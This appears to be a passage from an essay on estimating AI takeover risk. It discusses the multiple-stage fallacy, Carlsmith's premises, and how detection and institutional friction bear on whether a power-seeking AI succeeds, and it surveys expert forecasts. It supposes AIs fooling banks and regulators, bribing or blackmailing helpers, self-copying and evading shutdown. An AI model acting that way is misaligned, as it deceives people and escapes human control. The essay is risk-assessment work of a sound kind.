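In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to a little under 2 percent. Trump won, and Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* as his main example of how a list of stages can make an event look less likely than it is.

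The most important mistake is to judge each stage without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky, who suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. Silver should have pictured a Trump who had already won several rounds, and whom he would have had good reason to take more seriously.

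People also hesitate to give any stage a very high probability, perhaps because they have read about overconfidence. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, this implied something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then getting through the convention. If someone avoids such high figures and gives each of ten stages 70 percent, the combined probability is less than 3 percent.

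Both mistakes are easy to make with organizational friction. An AI that has already fooled a bank and a regulator is probably good at fooling people, or is operating in a country with lax checks, so it has a better than average chance of fooling the next official. The Oakland calculation of *p*⁷⁰ ignores this dependence.

The mixture above contains the same mistake. Carlsmith's fifth factor applies only after power-seeking AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, and an AI that depends heavily on people is less likely to get that far. Suppose that the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 describe AIs *before* the damage, and that the three kinds reach it with probabilities 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95. The average is

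0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.65,

which is Carlsmith's fourth factor. Among the AIs that have done the damage, the weights are then 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. The fifth factor rises from 0.35 to 0.43 and the total from 4.5 to 5.5 percent. The AI in each group is no more capable than before. The total is higher only because the AIs that friction would have stopped have mostly dropped out by the fifth step.

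Critics of the idea of a multiple-stage fallacy reply that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, because the probability that *A* and *B* both happen always equals the probability of *A* times the probability of *B* given *A*. Some outcomes need many things to happen, and a single overall estimate can hide them. One nomination also proves little about the method, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen.

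Carlsmith multiplies conditional probabilities, but accepts that a longer list of premises tends to lower the result and that people find it hard to fully imagine all the earlier premises being true. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. He gave this check little weight because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

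A sensible compromise for including friction is to multiply the probabilities of only the steps the plan requires, and to consider at each step what sort of AI would have got that far.

### When the AI has another way

A careful study of one route may show that it would probably fail, but the AI may have others. If a heavily dependent AI has three independent routes that each succeed with probability 0.1, at least one succeeds with probability

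1 − 0.9³ = 0.27.

Replacing 0.1 with 0.27 in the mixture raises the total from 4.5 to 5.6 percent, which is more than Carlsmith's original figure. Overlooking two routes can therefore affect the estimate more than everything the assessor has learned about how the first route fails.

More than one AI may seek power, and Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns the combined effect of all such systems. If 20 AIs made independent attempts, each with a 3 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 46 percent. But the attempts would probably not be independent, because the first failure might lead governments to restrict every similar system, or several AIs might interfere with each other.

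An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, warns about the opposite exaggeration, making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes with a 5 percent chance each would give about a 40 percent chance that at least one works. But suppose that all ten require the AI to stay hidden for a year, which has a 10 percent chance, and that each then independently has a 50 percent chance of working. Each route still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 10 percent, because they all fail if the AI is discovered.

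An assessor should therefore look for what the routes share before combining them.

### Counting friction twice

Carlsmith's 0.40 already leaves a 60 percent chance that people contain the AI, and some of that presumably reflects the difficulty of taking over a world full of people and institutions. Someone who halves the 0.40 after reading about failed coups may be counting that difficulty twice. Rebuilding the fifth factor from its parts, as the mixture does, is safer than discounting Carlsmith's figure.

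Historical success rates cause the same problem of double counting. About half of attempted coups succeed, and that rate already reflects the attempts that failed because a colonel refused or an informer talked. An assessor who starts from that rate and then multiplies by a separate chance of avoiding exposure counts the risk of exposure twice. Likewise, if the 0.1 for a heavily dependent AI is meant to include detection, the assessor can use the table of detection over time to choose that figure, but using the table to reduce it afterwards would count detection twice.

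The decision to try is a less obvious case. If friction deters some AIs from starting, it has already lowered the fourth factor, and the remaining attempts should succeed more often than the average plan an AI might consider.

One way to avoid all of these problems is to list the failures each factor includes. If "an accomplice goes to the police" appears under two factors, one of those entries is a mistake.

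### What skeptics and worried experts disagree about

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which 22 people explained their estimates of the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They debated the question for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other experts on AI. The discussion barely brought the groups closer. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent.

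These figures are not directly comparable to Carlsmith's, because the study counted only human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and comfortable would not have counted. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the skeptics gave a median of 1 percent and the other group gave 32 percent, so part of the skeptics' confidence came from the difficulty of killing people in remote places.

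Both groups expected very capable AI. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. Much of their disagreement about what would happen next concerned organizations.

Skeptics expected some important tasks to still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and physical skills to arrive later than mental ones. They also thought companies and consumers would take a long time to adopt new technology. The median skeptic saw a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of cost, a collective decision or some other reason. The median in the concerned group was 4 percent.

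Concerned participants replied that an AI would not need robots, because it could act through computer systems or through people who helped willingly or were bribed or blackmailed. But one of them said that the most interesting point from the other side was how long it might take to integrate AI into the economy.

The groups also disagreed about how well institutions would defend against AI. One skeptic compared society to an immune system that reacts to each smaller harm before a larger one can follow. Concerned participants thought governments had done too little about nuclear weapons and climate change, and said that regulation usually comes years after the first problems. Both groups saw institutions as unreliable, which skeptics expected to hinder the AI and concerned participants expected to hinder the response to it.

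In a recorded conversation between two people using the aliases Blake and Wesley, Blake, a skeptic, argued that the world is too complicated for any theory of catastrophe to unfold as written. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" He accepted that events would surprise everyone, but could not see why nearly all the surprises should favour people. His question is worth asking of any argument from friction, since confusion can also keep people from coordinating to shut an AI down.

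The same disagreement appeared in how the participants built their estimates. Skeptics tended to treat extinction as the outcome that required many steps, while one concerned participant wrote that avoiding extinction required them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary of the study, suggested that concerned people rely on long arguments because they are predicting a break with history, while skeptics can point out that nothing like it has happened. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade forecasters with good records is a strong sign that the argument for concern is too weak.

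### Lower risk or only delay

The skeptics' answers about the distant future show how much of their optimism was about timing. The study asked about a wider group of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe drop in human well-being, whether from misuse of AI or from AI acting against people's wishes.

| When at least one of these outcomes first happens | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
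|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to 100 percent.)

The two groups nearly agree on the risk over a thousand years. The skeptics mostly expected the harm later, which fits their view that institutions and technology change slowly. They also gave later dates for when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future. Their median was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

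But the table does not prove that friction merely postpones a takeover. It includes harm that people do to one another with AI, and nobody has a track record with thousand-year forecasts. Delay can also reduce the risk itself if people use the time to make AI safer or learn to control it. The skeptics' immune system depends on this kind of delay, because people need enough time to respond to each warning.

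Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. The best one was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. These abilities would let an AI manage with fewer people, and the median skeptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent after such a finding. But learning whether the finding had occurred would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, the researchers calculated. Evidence about robots mattered even less, although several skeptics had cited physical skills as an obstacle. Nine of the 11 skeptics said that their estimate would not change if an AI-controlled robot assembled a detailed model of a Ferrari. They might learn little from one demonstration about how soon robots could run a mine.

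Track records do not settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term questions from an earlier and larger contest, held in 2022. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. That is a reason to expect capable AI sooner than either group did, but it gives little evidence about how institutions would cope with it.

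More recent forecasts mostly give dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

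In the same survey, experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity in importance, a 24 percent chance that it would rank with agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Both the experts and the superforecasters had raised their expectations since the previous summer. Slow adoption would lower these figures, but only because the question stops at 2040. An assessor can use such answers to judge how soon an AI might stop needing people, but not how often its plans would fail.

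Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 update leaves institutions out almost entirely. They used METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate to calculate that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance by then. They now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They are forecasting when AI will have certain capabilities, and they assume there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, the one human decision that could change those dates.

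| Forecast | What it predicts | How it treats organizational friction |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues | 0.12% risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | As lower risk this century, and largely as delay for a wider set of harms |
| Concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues | 20% risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | As some delay for AI, and as a weakness in the human response |
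| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it comes this century | At most as delay |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best AI researchers in 2027 | Hardly at all, apart from a deliberate slowdown |

An early date does not automatically raise the fifth factor. If AI can do all white-collar work by 2028 but robots are still scarce, the heavy-dependence figure would still apply to an AI that acted that year, but the monthly chance of detection could already be lower because fewer employees would be watching. An assessor who moves the date forward should revise the weights and the detection rate separately, because one can change without the other.
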